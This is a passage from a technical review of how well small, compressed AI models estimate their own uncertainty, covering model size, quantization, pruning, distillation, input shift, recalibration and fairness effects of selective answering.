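Stated confidence is almost useless at 0.6 billion parameters, improves up to about 4 billion, and then levels off. Agreement is better than stated confidence at every size and keeps improving as models grow. Lucky guesses explain only part of these differences. At 0.6 billion parameters, stated confidence achieves 8% of the possible improvement over chance, measured against the ceiling of 0.83, and agreement achieves 39%. At 32 billion, stated confidence achieves 40% and agreement achieves 67%.

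The AUROC of token probabilities varied less regularly with model size. It was 0.57 for the smallest model, 0.65 at 4 billion parameters, 0.57 at 8 billion and about 0.70 for the two largest models in the table. A developer who compared only the 4-billion and 8-billion models could conclude that larger models give a worse signal.

Tao and colleagues also had a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how confident the wording of each answer sounded. By this measure the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.76 and the largest only 0.71. They explain that small models often failed to follow the instructions, and that the judge gave low confidence ratings to these replies, many of which were wrong. A phone couldn't run that judge, but it could use simple rules to detect replies in the wrong format and defer those questions to a larger model.

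The comparison leaves out replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. The smallest model produced up to 5,000 of these on a test of 12,032 questions, so the table covers only the questions where it roughly followed instructions. A device would have to defer the remaining questions or try again, which lowers the small model's coverage.

Training can matter as much as size. Qwen3 models with further training to follow instructions had lower calibration errors and higher AUROCs than the versions without it. With reasoning switched on, the 4-billion-parameter model's uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of the far larger GPT-4.1. Amit and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning lowered AUROC. The reasoning results are less certain, because some models ran out of space before answering and Tao and colleagues excluded those replies. If the excluded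 questions were mostly hard, the remaining test was easier.

"Size" can mean the total number of parameters or the number used for each token. One Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, although agreement worked slightly less well. The first model needs far less computation per token, but at 4 bits per parameter it would still take up about 15 GB, which is more memory than the phones described earlier have.

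### What disagreement between small models misses

Sampling one model several times is different from building an ensemble of separately trained models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) studied how disagreement within such ensembles changes with size. They measured how well models predict the next token of ordinary text, using 72 comparisons between public models and 35 between small models they trained themselves.

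Some loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect predictor couldn't know which word a writer will choose next. For a calibrated model, the rest is epistemic uncertainty. If $\bar L$ is the average loss of the ensemble's members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and $E$ the unavoidable loss, then

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

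The visible part is the loss that combining the members removes. If the ensemble averages its members' log probabilities, this part equals a measure of how much the members disagree. The invisible part is the error that remains in the combined prediction, including errors the members share.

The same split is easier to calculate with squared errors. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, and two small models give it 0.6 and 0.4. Their squared errors average 0.17, while their average prediction, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.16. The disagreement between the models accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.17, because both predictions are far too low.

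Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that both parts shrink as the number of parameters $N$ grows, roughly following power laws:

$$\text{visible} \approx c\,N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{invisible} \approx A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was between 0.08 and 0.20 and $\alpha$ between 0.17 and 0.33, depending on the series of models. In every series $\alpha$ was larger, so the invisible part shrank faster.

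For ensembles that paired a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, $\gamma$ was 0.118 and $\alpha$ was 0.276. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part of the epistemic loss by 24% and the invisible part by 47%. Suppose a small ensemble has 100 units of epistemic loss, of which 20 are visible. After the increase, about 15 visible and 42 invisible units remain, so the visible share rises from 20% to 26%.

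Shrinking the models makes them disagree more, but their shared errors grow faster than their disagreement, probably because models of the same small size have similar limits. If none of them can store an obscure fact, they may all replace it with the same common one. Agreement among small models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among large ones.

The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody knows the unavoidable loss $E$. A lower estimate of $E$ increases the invisible part and leaves the visible part unchanged. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a range of values for $E$ and found that the visible share may rise only slowly. They also ran a check that doesn't need $E$, using a larger model as a stand-in for the perfect predictor. The visible share again rose overall with model size in all five groups of models. These results are averages over next-token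 predictions, so they don't directly give the AUROC of an ensemble that answers questions.

### Several small networks or one larger one

A device with room for two small networks also has room for one network twice the size. Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that a larger single model can match the performance of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 that ensembles of language models can do better than one larger model if developers train on the same data many times and tune the training to prevent overfitting.

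Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared one larger model with a combination of smaller ones, using the same training data and total number of parameters. This comparison is useful for a device because both options need about the same storage and computation. Their fitted exponent for Pythia, a series of open language models, implies that doubling a model's size removes about 12% of its avoidable loss. Combining two models of the original size is therefore better only if it removes more than that.

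Most of the ensembles tested had a higher loss than the larger model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, because the benefit of a larger model falls faster with size than the benefit of combining several models. If both trends continue, ensembles will have the lower loss beyond some size. They already had the lower loss in some tests on specialized text, such as chess games, music notation and chemical formulas. The members of an ensemble can disagree several times as much on such text as on other text, so combining them removes more of the loss.

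For a small device with familiar inputs, these results favour one larger network over an ensemble. But they compare prediction loss, and an ensemble also provides a confidence signal: the disagreement between its members. In the larger public models, disagreement was better than a single model's entropy or a linear probe at identifying where the model had the most to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues don't report a similar advantage for the smaller models.

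A phone could save storage by building an ensemble from one language model and several small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters, but the ensemble's members would then be much more alike. Two models that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independently trained models have. By the same formula, models that shared the first 62.5% of training kept about 30% of that disagreement, and adapters added at that point reduced it by a further factor of two to four, to roughly 8% to 15%. Zamyatin and colleagues found a similar problem in an ensemble of image classifiers that shared nearly all their weights.

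### Evidence that size matters less

Probes are the clearest example of a confidence signal that barely depends on model size. Cohen and colleagues trained linear probes on three Llama models that had not been instruction-tuned, to predict whether each model's answers were right. Averaged over 16 datasets, the probes were correct 67.4% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.0% for the 3-billion model and 68.7% for the 8-billion model.

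Instruction training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 72.5%, a larger gain than from having eight times as many parameters. Qwen3 14B showed no such gain, averaging 72.3% without instruction training and 72.0% with it. All these averages use the best layer for each dataset.

The share of correct predictions is a weaker measure than AUROC. If a model gets 80% of questions wrong, a probe that always predicts a mistake is correct 80% of the time. Small models make more mistakes, so unless the test contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their probes could score higher for this reason alone, which would hide some of the effect of size. One of the highest scores for the 1-billion-parameter model, 85.7%, was on PopQA, whose obscure questions are hard for small models.

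Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, made accuracy equal across three models. They trained probes on easy questions and tested them on harder ones from the science, technology and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro. On the full test, the largest model had the best Brier score:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.74 |
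| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.68 |

They then kept only the 780 questions that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong, which gave each model an accuracy of 54.3%. On these questions the order reversed, with the lowest Brier score for the 8-billion-parameter model and the highest for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger models' advantage on the full test therefore came from their higher accuracy.

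A shortage of useful training examples explains this result at least as well as size does, so the result doesn't show that size makes confidence estimates worse. The probes learned from questions that the models almost always answered correctly. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so their probes have fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Easy, another set of easy science questions, the models got 7.1%, 2.9% and 2.1% wrong, in order of size. When Hager and colleagues trained probes on versions of the models deliberately made less certain, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size. The three models also come from different companies, so size is not the only difference between them.

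Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models, whose known sizes ranged from 7 to 123 billion parameters. They checked whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of the instructions or the answer changes, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning does. Larger models did slightly better, but the trend varied between methods and model series. With most methods, confidence changed too little when the meaning changed. Some probes use the model's state at the end of the question, before it answers, so their scores can't depend on which answer it gives. In a simulation, a score based only on the difficulty of the question reached an AUROC of 0.83. A method can therefore achieve a high AUROC by identifying hard questions, without using any information about the particular answer.

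### Long texts

A tenfold increase in model size may hardly improve calibration on long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of a model's predictions as it generates text with its loss on human-written text. In a calibrated model, the two are equal. A model with higher entropy is less certain than its performance justifies and tends to become incoherent, while one with lower entropy is overconfident and tends to repeat itself.

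In tests of models with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, mostly without instruction training, entropy was too high and rose as the text grew longer. The error shrank with model size as a power law, with an exponent of about −0.05 for encyclopedia articles and stories and about −0.3 for computer code. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters would reduce the error by only about 19% for articles and stories, compared with about 72% for code.

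Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words and ideas are the reason. A model that writes something it saw only once in training then has to continue from an unfamiliar passage, and the errors build up. More training data makes some rare items familiar but also brings in new ones. In a simplified version of this process, suppose the item at rank $i$ in order of frequency has a probability proportional to $1/i^{a}$. The chance of producing an item that the model saw only once then shrinks with the number of training examples $m$ as

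$$m^{1/a-1}$$

For ordinary text, $a$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data barely helps. For code, $a$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value.

The problem is therefore not much worse in a phone-sized model than in a large one. Instruction training lowers entropy, and in the largest models it lowers it too much. This kind of calibration concerns whole texts, so it doesn't show whether a model can identify its own false sentences.

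### Image classifiers

The idea that larger networks are more overconfident comes mainly from image classifiers, such as the 5-layer and 110-layer networks that Guo and colleagues compared in 2017. After temperature scaling, however, the 110-layer network was better calibrated than the 5-layer one.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the tendency for calibration to get worse with size was weaker in newer networks, and that size didn't fully explain the differences between designs. In 2023, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv compared 523 existing classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Networks trained on another network's outputs, a method called distillation, consistently had better uncertainty estimates than those with ordinary training. One vision transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, while EfficientNetV2-XL, a large convolutional network,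 couldn't reach that accuracy however few images it classified.

Ghanathe and Wilton compared networks closer to the size that a microcontroller can run. While developing QUTE, they trained versions of one network with one to four stacks, or groups of layers, on CIFAR-10 and tested each on clean and corrupted photographs.

| Stacks | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
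|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 3.4% | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 78% | 3.2% | 21% | 25% |
| 3 | 87% | 3.7% | 27% | 25% |
| 4 | 89% | 5.6% | 25% | 43% |

Accuracy can't explain the largest network's high calibration error on corrupted photographs, because the three-stack network was about equally accurate. Adding accuracy and ECE suggests that the largest network's average confidence was about 68%, compared with about 46% to 52% for the other three. Ghanathe and Wilton's view is that smaller networks are less overconfident on corrupted inputs. The results support this only for the step from four stacks to three, since the smallest network had a slightly higher calibration error than the next two. All four were badly overconfident, so choosing a smaller network wouldn't make a confidence threshold safe in fog. Ghanathe and Wilton don't report AUROC for this test, which would show whether the smaller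 networks were any better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The amount of epistemic uncertainty that a method reports is also a poor guide. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured it in image classifiers of different sizes. In convolutional networks with 12 to 60 million parameters, it rose with size under IVON, a training method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight, but stayed roughly flat under Monte Carlo dropout. In vision transformers it fell with size. Rosso and colleagues suggest that larger transformers learn more stable features, so switching off parts of the network changes the prediction less. If a method reports less epistemic uncertainty for a large network than for a small one, the large network may have learned more, or the method may just produce less varied predictions.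 Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that all such measurements capture only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

### Which properties depend on size

On familiar inputs, model size has little effect on calibration after adjustment. Rescaling reduced calibration error to about 2% or less in both of Guo and colleagues' networks and in Shen's smallest Qwen model, although the Qwen model's confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

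Model size affects discrimination more for some confidence signals than for others. Stated confidence is not much better than chance until models reach roughly 4 billion parameters, and agreement among samples improves with size over the whole range that Tao and colleagues tested. Probes discriminate about as well at 1 billion parameters as at 8 billion. A developer with a very small language model and enough labelled questions should therefore try a probe before moving to a larger model just to get better confidence scores.

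The evidence is mixed on whether larger networks estimate uncertainty better for unfamiliar or corrupted inputs. The largest of Ghanathe and Wilton's networks was the most overconfident, but ensembles of small language models miss a larger share of their epistemic uncertainty than ensembles of large ones. These studies don't directly compare how well networks of different sizes separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Developers can't assume that a result for one size will hold for another, so they have to test the network they plan to ship.

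Coverage would depend on model size even if confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones equally well at every size. With a 10% limit on errors among the answered questions, and a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters could answer at most 28% of the MMLU-Pro questions in Tao and colleagues' test. The maximum is 59% for the 4-billion model and 77% for the 32-billion one.

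## Tests after compression and on changed inputs

Developers usually compress a network to fit the device's memory, and the device then usually receives inputs from new users, sensors and places. Either change can leave accuracy almost intact but shift the network's confidence enough to make the threshold chosen in the laboratory wrong.

### How quantization changes confidence

A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 slightly changes every score the network computes. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* that the answer can't change if each score moves by less than half of the top answer's lead over the runner-up. The confidence can still cross a threshold, however. With two labels, a threshold of 0.90 corresponds to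 a lead of 2.2. If rounding cuts an answer's lead from 2.3 to 2.1, its confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.89, and the device defers an answer it would have kept before rounding.

GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds a language model's weights layer by layer, aiming to preserve each layer's output on sample texts. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) tested it on two older series of models, BLOOM and OPT. According to the summary in Cacioli's *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), at 4 bits, confidence in the correct answers fell, calibration error rose, and the largest changes occurred on inputs where the original model was already unsure.

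Newer models show a similar but less uniform pattern. Yang and colleagues quantized eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits and tested them on nine datasets. Depending on the method, accuracy got worse in 76% to 85% of the 72 model-dataset pairs, and ECE got worse in 58% to 67%.

Quantization can also improve calibration. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantization methods to ten vision-language models, which label a picture by comparing it with short texts. ECE fell in nearly 40% of 20,160 test runs at 8 bits, and both ECE and accuracy improved in 8.5%. Models trained on carefully selected pictures often became better calibrated, but ECE rose by 49% for those trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection from the web.

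Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding noise reduces overconfidence. This doesn't fit their measurements well, because some of the models that improved were already underconfident. They also report an average ECE of 1.1% for quantized models after retuning one scale factor, compared with 6.9% for the originals. The originals weren't retuned this way, so much of the gain may come from the retuning, which is essentially temperature scaling.

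Quantization may not affect all subjects equally. Cacioli ran Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in a format that uses roughly 5 bits for most weights. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Subject | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| History | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geography | 0.67 | 0.63 |
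| Science | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The subjects stayed in the same order, but the gap between best and worst grew from 0.04 to 0.09. Each subject had 581 to 956 questions, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

Cacioli also used the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence detects mistakes by a measure of performance on the task. By this ratio, arts went from the best subject at 16 bits to the worst at 5 bits, mainly because the denominator changed. Cacioli blames this difference between precisions for a failed experiment. Science had been the model's weakest subject in an earlier test at about 5 bits with other questions, so Cacioli trained the model to improve its confidence on science. The training didn't help when the model was tested at 16 bits, where science was already the second-best subject. However, on the 3,000 shared questions, science was the best subject even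 at 5 bits, so the change of questions may matter as much as the change of precision.

### Quantization that preserves doubt

Yang and colleagues tried to keep a model's uncertainty intact by changing the sample texts that GPTQ uses. Developers often take these from Wikipedia, where few passages put the model close to a decision between two answers. The alternative has three steps:

1. Run the full-precision model on candidate questions and calculate its doubt, $1-(p_1-p_2)$, from the probabilities of its two favourite answers. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt of 0.98.
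2. Fill three quarters of the 128 sample texts with the most doubtful questions and the rest with ordinary text.
3. Run GPTQ as usual.

The change adds no work on the device. In a test where models had to decide whether a passage contained the answer to a question, 4-bit models made with the mixture reached the same decision as their originals 85% of the time, compared with 74% for Wikipedia samples and 81% for doubtful questions alone. On six multiple-choice datasets, however, models made with the mixture agreed with the originals only 82% of the time, while a different 4-bit method that needs no sample texts reached 86%.

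These figures measure closeness to the original model, so a method that scores well also preserves the original's overconfidence. Even the best mixture reversed 15% of the decisions about whether a question was answerable, which is too many for a developer to reuse the old threshold without checking it.

### Risk control at 16, 8 and 4 bits

It is safer to choose the threshold again after compression. Salem and colleagues did this for three language models on ARC-Challenge, the school science questions that Shen also used, aiming for a selective risk of at most 10% with 95% assurance. For each precision, they randomly split the 1,172 questions in half 500 times, chose a threshold on one half with the Clopper-Pearson bound and tested it on the other.

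| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Coverage | Average selective risk | Trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| | 8 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 7.0% | 8% |
| | 4 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9% |
| | 8 | 81.8% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 11% |
| | 4 | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9% |
| | 8 | 76.0% | 20.7% | 4.5% | 11% |
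| | 4 | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 15% |

Average risk stayed below the limit at every precision, but compression reduced coverage. At 4 bits, Gemma lost less than 4 points of accuracy but four fifths of its coverage. A model with 74.1% accuracy could answer 82% of questions at this risk limit if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, so Gemma's confidence scores limited its coverage much more than its accuracy did.

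The limit failed in 8% to 15% of trials, more often than the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set. The test's design probably contributes too, because the procedure searches 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple attempts, and a calibration half with unusually few mistakes leaves more of them for the test half. The 16-bit models had similar failure rates, so quantization isn't the main cause. Salem and colleagues didn't test a 4-bit model with the threshold chosen for the 16-bit model, so the results don't show how much risk a developer would take by skipping recalibration.

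### Pruning

Pruning removes individual weights or whole parts of a network. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, tested what happens when a pruned image classifier replaces the original but keeps using the threshold that sent the original's least confident 10% of images to human review. Where the two networks were almost equally accurate, the replacement changed 7% to 10% of the decisions to accept or review an image. If the pruned network also sends 10% of images to review, a 10% change means that half of the images people used to check are now accepted without review.

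Kim proves that equal accuracy can't rule this out. Start with any network, leave all its answers as they are, and move the top probability to the other side of the threshold on any chosen share of inputs. Accuracy is identical, yet the share of changed decisions can be anything from 0% to 100%. A more useful result limits the damage. If $c$ is the original confidence, $t$ the threshold and $\Delta$ the change in confidence, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

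$$P(\text{decision changes}) \le P(|c-t|\le\varepsilon) + P(|\Delta|>\varepsilon)$$

If 4% of inputs lie within 0.02 of the threshold and pruning moves the confidence by more than 0.02 on 3% of inputs, at most 7% of decisions change. Developers can also count the changes by running the original and pruned networks on the same unlabeled inputs, but they need labels to tell whether the new decisions are worse.

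In language models, attention layers relate each token to earlier ones and use a lot of memory. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 of these layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing eight of Llama 3 8B's 32 attention layers lowered its score on an easy science test only from 81.5% to 80.6%. For Llama and Mistral models, calibration error tended to grow as the researchers removed more layers, and it sometimes varied widely even while accuracy stayed steady. Qwen models became better calibrated at judging the sentiment of short texts, possibly because their confidence and accuracy fell together.

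Recalibrating a pruned network can restore its coverage guarantee without restoring the information lost in pruning. In *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) removed half of the weights in the prunable layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and then built conformal prediction sets. On a task with 14 categories, the sets contained the correct category 90% of the time, as intended, but held 10.1 categories on average. Choosing categories at random would reach 90% with an average of 12.6.

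Shihab and colleagues reduced the average to 8.6 by also protecting weights that strongly affect the conformal score $s$. For each weight $\theta_j$ they estimate

$$I_j = \theta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

which approximates how much the score would move if the weight became zero. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.6%. Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the conformal score, though. In a comparison using another pruning method, an older technique based on ordinary training gradients gave sets of 9.2 categories and the new one 9.0.

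Some systems discard parts of the input and leave the weights unchanged. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) tested models that divide a picture into pieces, drop most of them, and answer yes-or-no questions about the objects in it. With the temperature chosen before pruning, one pruning method had an ECE of 18%. Choosing new temperatures lowered every method's ECE to 7% or less, but the AUROC of the method that had started at 18% stayed at 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the unpruned model.

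Adjusting confidence using both the original score and the predicted answer raised AUROC to at least 0.81 for every method. Most mistakes were "no" answers about objects that were present, so the adjustment could improve the ranking by lowering the confidence of every "no". Rescaling the confidence score alone can't improve the ranking, as proved earlier. The adjustment wouldn't carry over to open-ended answers.

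### Distillation

Distillation trains a small student model to match the probabilities of a larger teacher. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that this passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration. The student can also inherit the teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of 44.7%, and its student had an average confidence of 48% but an accuracy of 26.6%.

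A second student learned from a probe on the teacher's hidden states instead of from the teacher's final probabilities. The probe's confidence of 52% nearly matched its accuracy of 50.3%. The student trained on it had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, so better training targets cut the student's overconfidence from 21 percentage points to 6. A student can benefit from a teacher whose probabilities are informative, which may also help explain why Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv found better uncertainty estimates in distilled image classifiers.

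A different problem arises when the teacher has information that the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied self-distillation, where teacher and student are the same model but the teacher also receives a demonstration or the correct solution. This extra information justifies the teacher's high confidence, but the student learns to express the same confidence without it. On science questions, Qwen3 8B's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. Its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 to 48 points, although the paper describes the result as worsening overconfidence.

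The ranking worsened more clearly in a test of using software tools. The share of pairs in which a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, largely because nearly every answer had the same confidence. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by having the student attempt each training question several times, then training it to give its success rate as its confidence. The share rose to 56%, and accuracy didn't fall. Eight attempts per question were enough, and the method adds no work on the device.

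These experiments don't cover agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A student's early mistakes lead it into situations its teacher would rarely meet, so confidence estimates fitted on the teacher's runs may be too high for the student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers have largely not tested whether calibration carries over to smaller agents.

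### When the inputs change

Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for tests on changed inputs in 2019 with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on clean data, then tested them on increasingly degraded data, such as photographs with blur or noise added at five levels of severity. Calibration worsened with every method as the changes grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean data but much less well on corrupted data. Deep ensembles generally held up best, although Zamyatin and colleagues' results on corrupted photographs showed that ensembles also have limits.

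A developer who tests a compressed model only on artificially corrupted images could be misled into thinking that quantization made it safer. Bouguerra and colleagues studied 8-bit models that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Quantization improved the models' robustness to noise, blur and simulated weather by an average of 8.9%, but slightly reduced it on natural changes such as sketches and unusual photographs of familiar objects. The researchers argue that rounding obscures faint, detailed features and makes the model rely on coarse shapes. Noise and blur mostly damage fine detail, but recognizing an object in an unfamiliar style may depend on that detail.

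Sensor drift is harder to notice than fog because it is slow. If selective risk starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point a month as an electrode wears out, the device passes a 10% limit after ten months without any sudden change. A threshold that follows recent inputs, like TCUQ's, can adjust to the drift and hide it. New users, by contrast, can change the result immediately. In QUMPHY's blood-pressure tests, the method with the most reliable error estimates for familiar patients did worse than a deep ensemble for new ones.

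Changing the instructions given to a language model can cause a distribution shift. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3 4B with an ordinary prompt, then prompted the model to reason before answering. With the same threshold, coverage fell from 87% to 67%, yet selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold reduced risk to 6.7% but also cut coverage to 36%. Making the prompt more formal had little effect, and risk was 7.8% with the original threshold.

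### Why a certificate lapses

A certificate limits the error rate on inputs like those in the calibration set. Suppose a threshold has a selective risk of 10%, and 8% of the retained inputs are then replaced by an unfamiliar kind on which the model is confident and always wrong. The risk becomes 0.92 × 10% + 8% = 17.2%. In general, if $P$ is the old distribution of retained inputs and their labels, and $Q$ the new one,

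$$R_Q \le R_P + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound rarely helps in practice, because estimating the distance requires labels from the new distribution, and developers with enough of those could simply recalibrate.

A shift in the other direction makes the model abstain unnecessarily. When Salem and colleagues calibrated on hard questions and tested on easy ones, the threshold was so strict that the model answered none of them, although a threshold calibrated on easy questions let it answer all of them with 0.8% errors. Calibrating Qwen3 4B on easy questions and testing it on hard ones, as judged by a different model, gave a selective risk of 23.3%. Shen's thresholds failed in a similar way when applied to questions about common misconceptions after being calibrated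 on science questions.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that keep changing. It adjusts the strictness of the prediction sets after each result. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses that the developers will tolerate, $\alpha_t$ the setting used at step $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. The update is

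$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the method reacts. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, each success raises the setting by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by 0.045. The table covers six readings and uses 99 calibration scores. A higher cut-off position means larger sets.

| Reading | $\alpha_t$ | Position of the cut-off score | Result |
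|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | Correct label in set |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90th | Correct label in set |
| 3 | 0.110 | 89th | Miss |
| 4 | 0.065 | 94th | Miss |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98th | Correct label in set |
| 6 | 0.025 | 98th | Correct label in set |

After two misses in a row, the sets are much larger, and they shrink again only slowly.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. If $\alpha_t$ drops below zero, the set includes every label and can't miss, so the setting rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so it falls. The setting therefore never strays far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the updates then gives

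$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

After 1,000 readings in the example, the share of misses is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. After 100 readings, the bound is 19 points, which is of little use.

This is an average over time and guarantees nothing about a particular reading. A method that returned every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time would satisfy it. A device could use the same kind of update for a confidence threshold, raising it after each accepted mistake and lowering it slightly otherwise. Like conformal risk control, this update would not limit selective risk.

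### Recalibrating without true labels

The update needs the correct label after every prediction. A phone keyboard gets one, because the user goes on to type the next word. A watch would need a cardiologist to read every trace. Deferral supplies some labels, but only for inputs with low confidence, so the device gets none for the answers it accepts.

One remedy is to check a few accepted answers at random. If a device accepts 100 answers a day and sends one of them for checking, it needs at least 29 days to collect the 29 error-free examples required to certify an error rate below 10% at a fixed threshold. Developers can speed this up by pooling examples from many users with similar inputs. When Salem and colleagues recalibrated Llama 3.1 8B for a new dataset, coverage was zero with 25 labelled questions, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

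A larger model can label the calibration questions instead of a person, but its mistakes can shift the new threshold. Random errors make the threshold too strict. Salem and colleagues found that wrong labels on 5% of the calibration questions cut Qwen3 4B's coverage from 85% to 57%, and wrong labels on 10% cut it to 9%. If the larger model repeats the small one's mistakes, it marks wrong answers as right, and the threshold becomes too lenient.

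Other substitutes use only unlabelled inputs. Developers can reweight the old calibration examples to match the new inputs. If hard questions are twice as common in use as they were in calibration, each hard example counts twice. For Llama, this raised coverage on the new dataset from 29% with the old threshold to 38%. Reweighting assumes that the model is as accurate as before on each kind of input. This assumption fails when a camera calibrated in clear weather is used in fog.

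In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed estimating accuracy on new inputs from confidence alone. If a model is right on 80% of labelled examples, developers find the confidence level that 80% of those examples exceed. If only 55% of new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 55%. Monitors such as SNAP-UQ and TCUQ also look for signs of falling accuracy. An alarm from any of these methods is a good reason to defer more often. But none of them can detect a change that makes answers wrong without affecting the inputs or the network's response to them, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the old deferral threshold still works.

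### Who gets fewer or worse answers

Even a threshold that works on average can harm particular groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can raise average accuracy and still widen the gaps between groups, sometimes by lowering accuracy for the group that already had the lowest. The danger is greatest when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a clue that happens to accompany the right answer in most of its training data. The model can then be very confident when it is wrong about people for whom the clue is misleading.

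A simple model shows how this works. Each answer has a margin equal to its confidence if it is right and to minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for group A and at −0.5 for group B. The device keeps only answers with a margin above 1 or below −1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 31% |
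| Coverage | 52% | 38% |
| Accuracy on accepted answers | 96% | 18% |

If the groups are equally large, overall accuracy rises from 57% to 63%, although group B now gets fewer answers and a larger share of them are wrong. For curves of this kind, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Abstention improved accuracy in every group when the researchers trained models to start with about equal accuracy across groups.

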